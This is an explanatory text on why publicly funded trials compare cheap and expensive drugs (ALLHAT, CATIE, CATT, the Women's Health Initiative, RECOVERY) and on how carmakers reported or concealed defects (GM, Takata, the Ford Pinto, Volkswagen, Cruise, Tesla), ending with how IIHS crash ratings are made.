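The trials before approval and the required studies after it usually don't show which of several approved drugs a doctor should choose. To get a blood pressure pill approved, a company needs to prove only that the pill lowers blood pressure more than a placebo. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health column, observes that companies therefore have little reason to test such drugs against each other.

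Companies have even less reason to test their drug against a cheap rival. Suppose a company sells a pill to a million patients for $500 a year, and an old pill for the same condition costs $20. If a trial shows that the new pill is better, the company might gain 100,000 patients, worth $50 million a year. If the trial shows a tie, doctors and insurers have a reason to switch to the old pill, and losing 400,000 patients would cost the company $200 million a year. Even with an 80% chance of winning, the company would on average gain nothing, and it would still have to pay for the trial. The makers of the old pill have little reason to pay for one either. Several companies usually sell a generic drug at a low price, so whichever of them paid for the trial would share the new customers with its competitors.

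Companies pay for trials against similarly priced rivals, as the manufacturers of the newer antipsychotics did. But trials against cheap drugs mostly depend on government funding. Governments pay for much of the medicine that patients use, so they save money when a cheaper drug works as well.

### Blood pressure pills

The largest such comparison was ALLHAT, the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded it to find out which drug doctors should try first for high blood pressure. From 1994 to 2002, investigators at 623 North American centers studied 42,418 people aged 55 or older who had at least one other risk factor for heart disease. They randomly assigned 15,255 people to chlorthalidone, a diuretic (which makes the kidneys remove salt and water), and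 about 9,050 to each of three newer drugs, amlodipine, lisinopril and doxazosin. Neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

The investigators stopped the doxazosin group early because its patients had more cardiovascular disease, including about twice as much heart failure as those on the diuretic. The other three groups had similar rates of the main outcome, a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. Over six years, it occurred in 11.5% of patients on the diuretic, 11.3% on amlodipine and 11.4% on lisinopril. Patients on the diuretic did better on some secondary outcomes. For example, 7.7% of them developed heart failure, compared with 10.2% of those on amlodipine.

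The ALLHAT investigators concluded that diuretics were superior, and critics objected that this overlooked the tie on the main outcome. But a tie was enough to favor diuretics for anyone paying for the drugs, because diuretics were much cheaper. *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention to increase the use of thiazide-based treatment* (Ashton, Khan and colleagues, 2007) reports that a veterans' hospital in Houston paid $0.63 for a 90-day supply of a similar diuretic and $63.54 for amlodipine, a difference of about $250 a year per patient. The paper puts the cost of ALLHAT at $102 million, while *The Evidence Gap* (2008), a *New York Times* article, puts it at $130 million. At the Houston prices, switching about 520,000 patients from amlodipine to the diuretic for one year would have saved enough to cover even the higher figure.

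### Antipsychotics and eye injections

The National Institute of Mental Health, another part of the NIH, paid for a similar comparison of schizophrenia drugs, the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). NIMH (2005) noted that the newer antipsychotics cost roughly 10 times as much as the older ones. CATIE had a five-year budget of $42.1 million, which also covered research on patients with Alzheimer's disease, according to *NIMH Launches Major Study Of Antipsychotic Effectiveness*.

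The schizophrenia trial ran from January 2001 to December 2004 at 57 US centers. Investigators randomly assigned patients to perphenazine, an older drug, or to one of four newer drugs, and followed them for up to 18 months. They measured how long patients stayed on the assigned drug, because a patient or doctor may stop a drug either because it doesn't work or because its side effects are too unpleasant. *Treatment persistence with aripiprazole once monthly* gives the results for 1,432 patients:

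| Drug | Stopped before 18 months |
|---|---|
| Olanzapine (newer) | 64% |
| Risperidone (newer) | 74% |
| Perphenazine (older) | 75% |
| Ziprasidone (newer) | 79% |
| Quetiapine (newer) | 82% |

Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but it caused more weight gain. Perphenazine ranked in the middle of the newer drugs. A later economic analysis, summarized in NIMH's *Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE)*, found that perphenazine cost less and was no less effective during initial treatment. The trial was a weaker test of perphenazine's long-term safety because the investigators did not give it to patients who already had tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause, and because 18 months is a short time for new cases to appear.

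The lack of incentive to compare existing treatments was clearest for two Genentech drugs used for wet macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage the center of the retina. Bevacizumab (Avastin) is a cancer drug, and ranibizumab (Lucentis) is a fragment of the same antibody that the FDA approved for the eye in 2006. Doctors could also inject small doses of bevacizumab into the eye, although Genentech had not developed it for that use. *Cost-effectiveness of ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* (Hurley, Matthews and Guymer, 2008) listed ranibizumab at $1,950 a dose and bevacizumab at $50. Genentech had nothing to gain from comparing them, because a finding that they worked equally well would encourage doctors to switch to the cheaper drug.

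The NIH's National Eye Institute funded the Comparison of AMD Treatments Trials (CATT), which compared Lucentis and Avastin in patients with wet age-related macular degeneration (AMD). Investigators assigned 1,208 patients to one drug or the other, given either monthly or only when an examination showed signs of active disease. After a year, the two drugs had improved vision about equally when given on the same schedule.

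Ranibizumab cost $23,400 per patient for a year of monthly treatment and bevacizumab cost $595, counting only the drug, according to *Treatment Options for Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. In practice the gap could be smaller, since many patients get fewer injections. The article also cites an estimate for Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, of about $16,100 for ranibizumab and $3,500 for bevacizumab in the first year.

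CATT did not settle whether bevacizumab is as safe as ranibizumab. In the first year, 24.1% of bevacizumab patients had a serious health problem outside the eye, usually one that required a hospital stay, compared with 19.1% of ranibizumab patients (*Antivascular Endothelial Growth Factor Agents for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*). With about 600 patients on each drug, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in 30. Many of the patients were around 80, an age at which hospital stays are common.

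### Hormone therapy and age

The Women's Health Initiative tested a use of hormones that were already on sale. Before 2002, many doctors prescribed them after menopause to prevent heart disease, as Wyeth's ghostwritten articles had encouraged. The investigators, funded mainly by the NIH, enrolled women aged 50 to 79. They gave 16,608 women with a uterus either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy either estrogen alone or a placebo.

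The investigators stopped the trial of the combined pill in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. *Cardiovascular Risk/Benefit Profile of MHT* reports that women taking it developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of women on placebo, had strokes at 1.41 times the rate and had clots in the veins at 2.11 times the rate. These increases were small in absolute terms. If 30 in 10,000 women would develop heart disease in a year without hormones, about nine more would develop it at a ratio of 1.29. Estrogen alone, which the investigators tested until 2004, raised the risk of stroke but did not clearly raise the risk of heart disease. Hormone use fell steeply around the world.

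The women in the trial had started hormones about ten years after menopause on average, whereas women usually seek treatment for hot flashes much earlier. Researchers later divided the results by age and time since menopause. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* gives heart disease ratios of 0.76 on the combined pill (95% interval 0.50 to 1.16) and 0.59 on estrogen alone (0.38 to 0.90) for women who started before 60 or within 10 years of menopause. Women who started at 70 or older, or more than 20 years after menopause, had a higher risk than those on placebo.

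This became known as the timing hypothesis, which holds that estrogen may protect healthy arteries but harm diseased ones. A smaller trial, ELITE, supports it. Estrogen slowed the thickening of arteries in women who had recently gone through menopause but not in older women. The evidence from the Women's Health Initiative is weaker. The confidence interval for the combined pill includes 1, the value for no effect, and comparing many subgroups carries the same risk of chance findings as measuring many outcomes did in Study 329.

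*Shifts in endocrine homeostasis and preventive hormone replacement therapy* reports that an analysis by age, with longer follow-up, still advised against hormones for preventing chronic disease, the use the trial set out to test. Current guidelines allow hormones for hot flashes in women under 60 or within 10 years of menopause. For those women, the first reports in 2002 probably made the treatment look more dangerous than it was.

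### Why ALLHAT changed prescribing so little

Doctors responded much less to ALLHAT. Stafford, Monti and colleagues (2006), in *Long-term and short-term changes in antihypertensive prescribing by office-based physicians*, found an immediate but short-lived rise in diuretic prescriptions. *The Evidence Gap* reports that the share of patients taking a diuretic rose from 30–35% to about 40% within a year and then stayed there.

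Two other surveys found different trends. *Changes in Antihypertensive Prescribing During US Outpatient Visits for Uncomplicated Hypertension* reports that diuretic prescriptions at visits for uncomplicated high blood pressure rose from 39% in the years through 2001 to 53% in 2003. Kent, Shimbo and colleagues (2014), in *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010*, looked only at older patients starting treatment and found that the share given the type of diuretic that ALLHAT favored fell from 19.2% in 2007 to 17.9% in 2010. About half of the patients studied had another condition, such as diabetes, that might justify a different drug. In both surveys, most doctors did not make a diuretic their usual first choice.

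Marketing is part of the explanation. Pfizer, which sold both amlodipine and doxazosin, learned from a survey in 2000 that few doctors had heard about the doxazosin result, and doxazosin sales barely changed that year. After the main results came out, companies promoted their newer drugs heavily and paid some speakers to present ALLHAT in ways that favored those drugs. One member of the committee overseeing the trial received more than $200,000 from Pfizer the following year, mostly for speaking. Curt Furberg, the committee's first chairman, eventually resigned in frustration.

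But some doctors had scientific reasons for their caution, and by 2002 the trial's question was out of date. John Flack of Wayne State University, who had consulted for drug companies, pointed out that many doctors now prescribed two or more drugs together, so it mattered less which one they tried first. Angiotensin receptor blockers, a newer type of drug, had also become popular during the trial, and ALLHAT had not tested them. Kent and colleagues add that later trials found no substantial differences between the main types of drug and that some of the expensive drugs ALLHAT tested became cheaper. Doctors who ignored ALLHAT may therefore have wasted money without doing their patients much harm.

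The public funder had also planned little effort to persuade doctors. In February 2006, more than three years after publishing the results, the heart institute announced a $3.7 million program to spread them. Ashton and colleagues tried a cheaper approach in Houston, with pocket cards, posters, lectures and reminders in patients' records. In the clinics that took part, the share of suitable patients on a diuretic rose by 9.1 percentage points in a year, compared with 5.8 points in the hospital's other clinics. The investigators did not assign clinics at random, and the other clinics turned out to be running their own campaign.

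### Yearly budgets

ALLHAT lasted eight years, but Congress sets the NIH's budget every year. In 2025 the NIH canceled many research grants early, including some that paid for clinical trials. The Trump administration also sought large cuts to the health department's budget that year, but Congress increased it, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the administration's new request, made in April 2026, would cut the NIH's budget by $5 billion, to $41 billion. AABB considers Congress unlikely to adopt the request as written.

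Agencies do not always spend the money Congress gives them. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on safer and better medical care, receives about $345 million a year. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (July 2026) reported that the agency had spent none of its 2026 money and was ending projects partway through. AcademyHealth's *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards* counted 150 awards that the agency did not renew between fall 2025 and summer 2026, leaving about $94 million unspent. Most recipients learned the reason only from a form letter in July 2026, typically almost a year after their money had stopped. Aaron Carroll, who heads AcademyHealth, said that some projects had already hired staff and recruited patients. A trial that stops halfway may have too few patients to answer its question.

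The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) has been better protected. Congress created this nonprofit in 2010 to fund comparisons of treatments, and pays for it through a trust fund that is set up for years at a time and financed partly by a levy on health insurance. PCORI (2026) announced another round of awards in August.

### RECOVERY

Public trials can also be quick. Britain's RECOVERY trial looked for drugs that would save the lives of hospital patients with COVID-19. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* notes that the trial began recruiting nine days after the investigators submitted the protocol. The University of Oxford was the sponsor, with support from a public research network. Between March 19 and June 8, 2020, 176 hospitals enrolled 11,303 patients, or about 140 a day.

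RECOVERY randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to usual care alone. On June 16, 98 days after submitting the protocol, the investigators announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths, by about a third among patients on ventilators. RECOVERY also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many people had promoted as a treatment, did not help. No company had much reason to pay for the dexamethasone trial because the drug was an old generic.

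The investigators kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that they modeled the trial on ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s that had succeeded because busy hospitals could fit it into ordinary care. Almost any patient hospitalized with COVID-19 could join, and the patient's own doctor judged whether a treatment was suitable. Using no placebo saved time, and a national system for patient data helped the investigators collect and process the results. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which is quick to observe and hard to misjudge even when doctors know who received the drug.

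Testing several drugs at once also made the trial more efficient. Suppose researchers test four drugs, with 2,000 patients on each and 4,000 receiving usual care for comparison. Four separate trials would need 24,000 patients, while one trial with a shared comparison group would need 12,000. RECOVERY's investigators could also drop a drug that failed and add a new one without setting up another trial. Like other British public trials, RECOVERY relied on hospitals that the state already funded.

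Other trials can't copy all of this. In a pandemic, thousands of people caught the same disease within a few weeks, and most of those who died did so quickly. Blood pressure drugs take years to prevent a noticeable number of heart attacks. In a painkiller trial, patients who knew which drug they were taking might rate their pain differently.

Researchers can still use existing records to make long studies cheaper. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension* (Yamal, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) followed ALLHAT's participants for up to 23 years through death records and Medicare bills, without calling them back to a clinic. It found no significant difference between the three drugs in deaths from cardiovascular disease. But the records did not include blood pressure, and participants could change drugs once the trial ended. By 2007 about 40% of each group had a prescription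 for a diuretic like the one ALLHAT had tested, so the comparison could not show the effect of taking one drug for 23 years.

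## What carmakers knew about defects and did not report

An American carmaker does not need a regulator's permission to sell a new model. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government sets safety standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and fuel systems, and the company itself certifies that its cars meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some models, but only after they have gone on sale.

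A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect, because the standards don't cover every part or every way a part can fail. The law relies on carmakers to report such defects. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement with General Motors (GM), sets out this duty. A company that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety must tell NHTSA within five working days, and must also notify owners and dealers.

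The five days therefore start only when the company decides, and a company that is still investigating can claim it has not decided. A federal court ruled in the 1980s that a carmaker cannot escape the duty by declining to reach a conclusion, so NHTSA can argue that a company should have decided sooner. But to argue this, the agency has to learn what the company's engineers knew, and most of the evidence is in the company's own files.

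Congress tried to reduce this dependence in 2000, after treads peeled off Firestone tires and Ford Explorers rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the tires. Ford had already replaced similar tires in Saudi Arabia and other countries, but the law did not require it to tell NHTSA about recalls abroad. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act required carmakers to report those recalls and to send early-warning data. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) set the rules for these data. Every three months, larger carmakers report the death and injury claims they have received, along with totals for warranty repairs, consumer complaints and similar records, sorted by model and type of part. They must do so whether or not they believe a car has a defect.

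### The General Motors ignition switch

GM's ignition switch is the best-documented case under this system, because GM paid for an inquiry into its own conduct and released the result. In March 2014 it asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate why it had taken so long to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). His law firm was already GM's outside counsel, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

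A small spring and plunger hold the ignition switch in the "run" position. GM's specification required a turning force, or torque, of at least 15 newton-centimeters to move it. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported a reading as low as 9.5 and warned that a fix could damage the switch in other ways. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the part, chose to leave it alone, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. He called it "the switch from hell". Valukas found no evidence that anyone else at GM knew at the time that the part was below specification. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that when a colleague asked DeGiorgio about the torque in 2004, he started two replies and sent neither.

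A heavy key ring, a bump in the road or the driver's knee could turn the weak ignition switch from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also stopped working, because GM had designed them not to inflate unless the switch was in "run". Crash ratings could not reveal the fault, since testers crash cars with the ignition on.

Complaints began as soon as the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. GM employees logged one that October and closed it without action, using a code that meant the part met requirements, according to a chronology in documents that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) released. In February 2005 GM sent dealers, but not customers, a bulletin warning that drivers could accidentally turn off the ignition and stall the car. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes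 a presentation to a GM committee the next month that listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM's safety staff opened an investigation on June 23 and closed it five days later with a plan for another bulletin. At one point they tried to reproduce the problem by driving around a company parking lot.

GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The engineers knew about the stalls but did not regard them as a safety problem, and did not understand that the airbags would fail too. They thought they were weighing the cost of a repair against an inconvenience, whereas the carmaker discussed earlier knew how many people its weak door latch would injure. The bulletin that GM sent dealers late in 2005 advised customers to lighten their key rings. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*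 (2014), GM left out "stall", which it considered a "hot" word that might suggest a more serious problem.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger spring and plunger for the switch but kept the old part number. Engineers use part numbers to identify which version of a part a car contains, so GM's records now showed the same switch in all Cobalts. Investigators later noticed that airbag inflation failures were much more common in cars from model years before 2008. They could not explain the difference, and DeGiorgio told them that he had never changed the switch.

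Outsiders solved the problem before GM did. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenage girls. He noticed that the ignition had been in "accessory" and connected this with the airbags' failure to inflate. GM did not assign an investigator to the airbag failures until August 2011. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart an old switch and a new one and compared them. GM then understood that someone had changed the part, but took another ten months to announce a recall.

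### Ignorance and concealment at GM

By 2007, people in and around GM collectively knew enough to explain the crashes. DeGiorgio knew the switch was weak. Other engineers had designed the airbags to stay off when the key was off. Lawyers were handling claims from crashes in which airbags had not inflated, and dealers had the bulletins about stalling. Valukas blamed the delay on a structure in which nobody had to put these facts together. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing, and the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at others.

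Valukas found no cover-up. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, summed up the findings as "incompetence and neglect". But the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* describes a scheme to conceal the defect from spring 2012 until February 2014. By the start of that period, investigators, supervisors and lawyers at GM knew that the switch could disable airbags. Some employees kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until they could present the problem and its solution together. Meanwhile, GM assured NHTSA that it acted promptly on safety defects, and its dealers sold used cars with the faulty switch under a GM safety certification. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect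 and had misled customers.

Ignorance can therefore account for much of the delay before 2012, but not for the roughly 20 months that followed. Some critics doubt that it explains even the earlier years. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls across the industry. If stalling was itself a safety defect, GM had enough information to report the problem in 2004, without knowing anything about the airbags. The center, an advocacy group, also complained that Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA for the recalled cars. Many of those claims probably had nothing to do with the switch, but they were an obvious place to look. Murphy and Diana DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the inquiry left important questions open, including whether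 GM's lawyers had withheld evidence in earlier lawsuits.

GM's guidance on wording made it harder to tell whether the company was unaware of defects or concealing them. A 2008 training presentation told employees to write "issue" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". If engineers avoid the word that triggers a legal duty, their managers may not realize that the duty exists, and a regulator who later reads the files will find less evidence that anyone knew. NHTSA made GM disown this advice and barred it from delaying a recall decision until it had found the exact cause or a remedy. The order applied only to GM.

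### The deaths and the penalty

In September 2015 GM acknowledged 15 deaths from its ignition switch. The compensation fund it paid for accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries (Los Angeles Times, *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million*, 2015). The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the fund, and GM could not appeal his decisions. He considered claims for passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and asked only whether the switch had caused the accident, not whether the driver had been speeding or drunk (Senate Commerce Committee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2015). He rejected more than nine in ten of the 4,343 claims, so he did not simply take claimants at their word. The true toll is probably closer to his figure than to GM's.

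GM's recall covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. The law allowed a fine of $7,000 per vehicle but capped the total at $35 million for a related series of violations, a limit reached at 5,000 vehicles. GM paid the maximum, about $16 for each vehicle it recalled. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* described this as the largest civil penalty ever to result from such an investigation. Congress raised the cap to $105 million in 2015.

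GM paid much more in the criminal case, forfeiting $900 million under an agreement that prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if it complied with the terms, which included an independent monitor. Prosecutors did not charge any individual employee. The forfeiture and the compensation fund together cost GM about $1.5 billion, while the change to the key that it had rejected would have cost about $2 million for all the recalled cars. Toyota had forfeited $1.2 billion the year before, for intentionally hiding information about defects from NHTSA.

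### Takata's falsified tests

Takata, a Japanese company that supplied airbags to most large carmakers, began its deception by falsifying test data. An airbag's inflator is a small metal canister in which a chemical burns to produce gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn so fast that the canister bursts and sprays metal fragments at the driver.

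Takata's own tests had shown its airbag inflators bursting. According to US prosecutors, from about 2000 its executives removed bad results from reports to carmakers and altered other figures. The carmakers relied on Takata to test its own product, much as doctors rely on a drug company's published trials. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for people the airbags had injured. Carmakers had to replace about 67 million inflators in the United States, where NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths.

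Carmakers also had their own warnings. A Takata inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, but Honda did not begin its first recall, of only about 4,000 cars, until 2008. In 2014 Honda admitted that over 11 years it had left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early-warning reports, eight of them involving Takata inflators. It blamed data-entry and coding errors. NHTSA fined it $70 million for this and for leaving out warranty claims. The TREAD Act was supposed to give the agency data that did not depend on a company's judgment, but the agency did not notice for a decade that most of Honda's death and injury claims were missing.

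### What the Ford Pinto memo was about

Many people believe that Ford calculated in the 1970s that it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix the car. The Pinto was a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published an internal Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved:

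| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo, which Ford wrote for NHTSA to argue against a proposed safety standard, concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks the industry sold in a year. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own estimate of what a death cost society, not what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits. Schwartz found no evidence that Ford's engineers had used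 the memo when they designed the Pinto.

He also thought the commonly cited death toll was much too high. *Mother Jones* had estimated at least 500 deaths, while NHTSA had counted 27 in fires after rear-end collisions. Overall, the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of the time, although its record on rear-end fires was worse.

Schwartz did not clear Ford. Ford's own crash tests had shown before production that the tank could fail at fairly low speeds, and its engineers knew of several inexpensive improvements. A California jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978, after NHTSA made an initial finding of a defect. Ford knew about a danger and chose not to pay for a fix, but the famous memo is poor evidence of that. The publicity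 may also have led other companies to avoid writing down comparisons of costs and safety benefits, even though regulators have to make them when deciding whether a standard is worth its cost.

### The university tests of Volkswagen's diesels

Outsiders with no access to Volkswagen's files uncovered its cheating on pollution tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates vehicle pollution, certifies each model before sale, mostly on the basis of the carmaker's own laboratory tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize the laboratory test from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

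The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit funded largely by charitable foundations, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. American limits were stricter, so it expected cars sold in the United States to do well on the road. In 2013 it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the cars' exhaust, for between $50,000 and $70,000 according to news accounts. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. They also drove one of the three, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

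| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta, 2012 | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat, 2013 | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below, except on some steep rural roads |

Both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them in a California state laboratory. Three cars are a small sample, and the engineers' 2014 report did not accuse anyone of cheating. But a faulty car would probably not pass in the laboratory and fail on the road so consistently. California's regulators and the EPA started asking questions, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations and a software update that did not solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

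Volkswagen had no control over the study, because the nonprofit chose the question and funded the work, and the university ran the tests and held the data. It also couldn't prevent the study, because anyone can rent or buy a car and drive it with instruments in the trunk. An independent laboratory would find it much harder to detect a fault like GM's, which caused a handful of crashes a year among millions of cars.

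### Crash reports from automated cars

Cars that partly or fully drive themselves record what happens in a crash, so the manufacturer often has the fullest account. Since June 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. For serious crashes, companies originally had one day to report and ten days to update the report. The order avoids the weakness in the defect law because companies must report a crash without having to decide that a defect caused it, though they still write the description themselves.

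On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. When its staff met regulators the day after the crash, they played a video of it but did not mention the dragging, and an unreliable internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings.

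Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. As at GM, lawyers the company hired put most of the blame on its culture. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

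NHTSA loosened the reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed. Carmakers had argued that the order produced many reports of little value. Carmakers' crash counts were already hard to compare, because Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains.

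In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That month, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a young woman while the car's Autopilot was on. Tesla had told the family's lawyers that it could not find important data from the crash. The family's expert recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made an honest mistake, and Tesla has contested the verdict.

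Tesla has also asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential business information, including the written description of each crash. It opposed a lawsuit by *The Washington Post* seeking the withheld details, arguing that competitors could use them to judge its software. In February 2026 the trade site Electrek reported that Tesla had changed its entry for a July 2025 robotaxi crash from property damage only to an injury that required hospital treatment. Waymo, its main competitor, makes its crash descriptions public. A late correction may be innocent, but readers can't judge whether the first entry was reasonable without seeing the description.

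### What NHTSA did with the data it had

Better reports help only if NHTSA's staff can interpret them. The agency had received GM's early-warning data, a copy of Trooper Young's findings and complaints from drivers. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and a related model, but colleagues saw no clear trend and declined. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, confirmed that the agency had recognized the airbag failures as a potential safety issue and decided not to investigate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) likewise describes missed opportunities to analyze information the agency already held.

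Part of the difficulty was that the early-warning categories include airbags and the electrical system but not the ignition switch, so carmakers could file similar failures under different headings or list the part as unknown. The public also sent more complaints than the staff could handle. In 2014 one employee was the first to read every complaint, about 330 a day, and set aside roughly nine out of ten.

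The DOT Office of Inspector General also criticized how NHTSA chose its cases, telling the Senate that the agency's defects office favored problems likely to end in a recall and did much of the investigating before it formally opened an investigation. The defects office could therefore pass over a pattern, such as the one involving the Cobalt's airbags, because nobody had yet found the cause.

NHTSA agreed to carry out all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, but progress was slow. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that 42% of the pre-investigation documents it sampled were missing from the agency's case system, and that the agency had not carried out its training plan for investigators. NHTSA began restructuring its defects office in 2016 and introduced a process that ranks problems by risk, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023). The auditors credited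 NHTSA with better data systems but found that it had missed its deadlines for all five types of investigation they examined (reproduced in Center for Auto Safety, *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*). The agency lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Reuters, mostly through government offers to pay employees who resigned.

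## Crash-test ratings by governments, consumer groups and insurers

NHTSA's defect investigators depend largely on what carmakers report, but its crash-test ratings do not, because anyone can buy a new car and crash it. Ratings also help buyers choose between cars, which safety standards don't do because every car on sale must meet them. A rating program puts competing models through the same test and publishes the results. Patients rarely get such a comparison of rival drugs unless a government pays for it.

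NHTSA runs the US New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups run its European counterpart, Euro NCAP. American car insurers pay for a third program at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organization.

### One rating from start to finish

For its moderate overlap test, which simulates an off-center head-on crash between two cars, IIHS usually chooses a model that sells well (PropertyCasualty360, 2017). If the model comes in several body styles, IIHS usually tests the most popular one, judged by the number of insurance policies, according to its *Test Vehicle Selection* (2021). It then buys the car from a dealer as an ordinary customer would, so the carmaker cannot supply a specially prepared one.

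The car hits a barrier at 40 mph. The barrier's face is aluminum honeycomb, which crumples roughly as another car would, and it overlaps 40% of the car's width on the driver's side. IIHS's *About our tests* compares the forces to those in a crash between two cars of equal weight, each going just under 40 mph. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and since 2022 one the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old has sat behind it.

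Engineers then measure how far the front of the car has pushed into the space where people sit. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, neck, chest and legs. Technicians also put greasepaint on the dummies before the crash, and the smears show what each dummy hit. If a dummy's head just missed the door frame, its sensors may show little, but a slightly taller driver could have died. IIHS combines these results into a published rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to the cars that do best across its tests.

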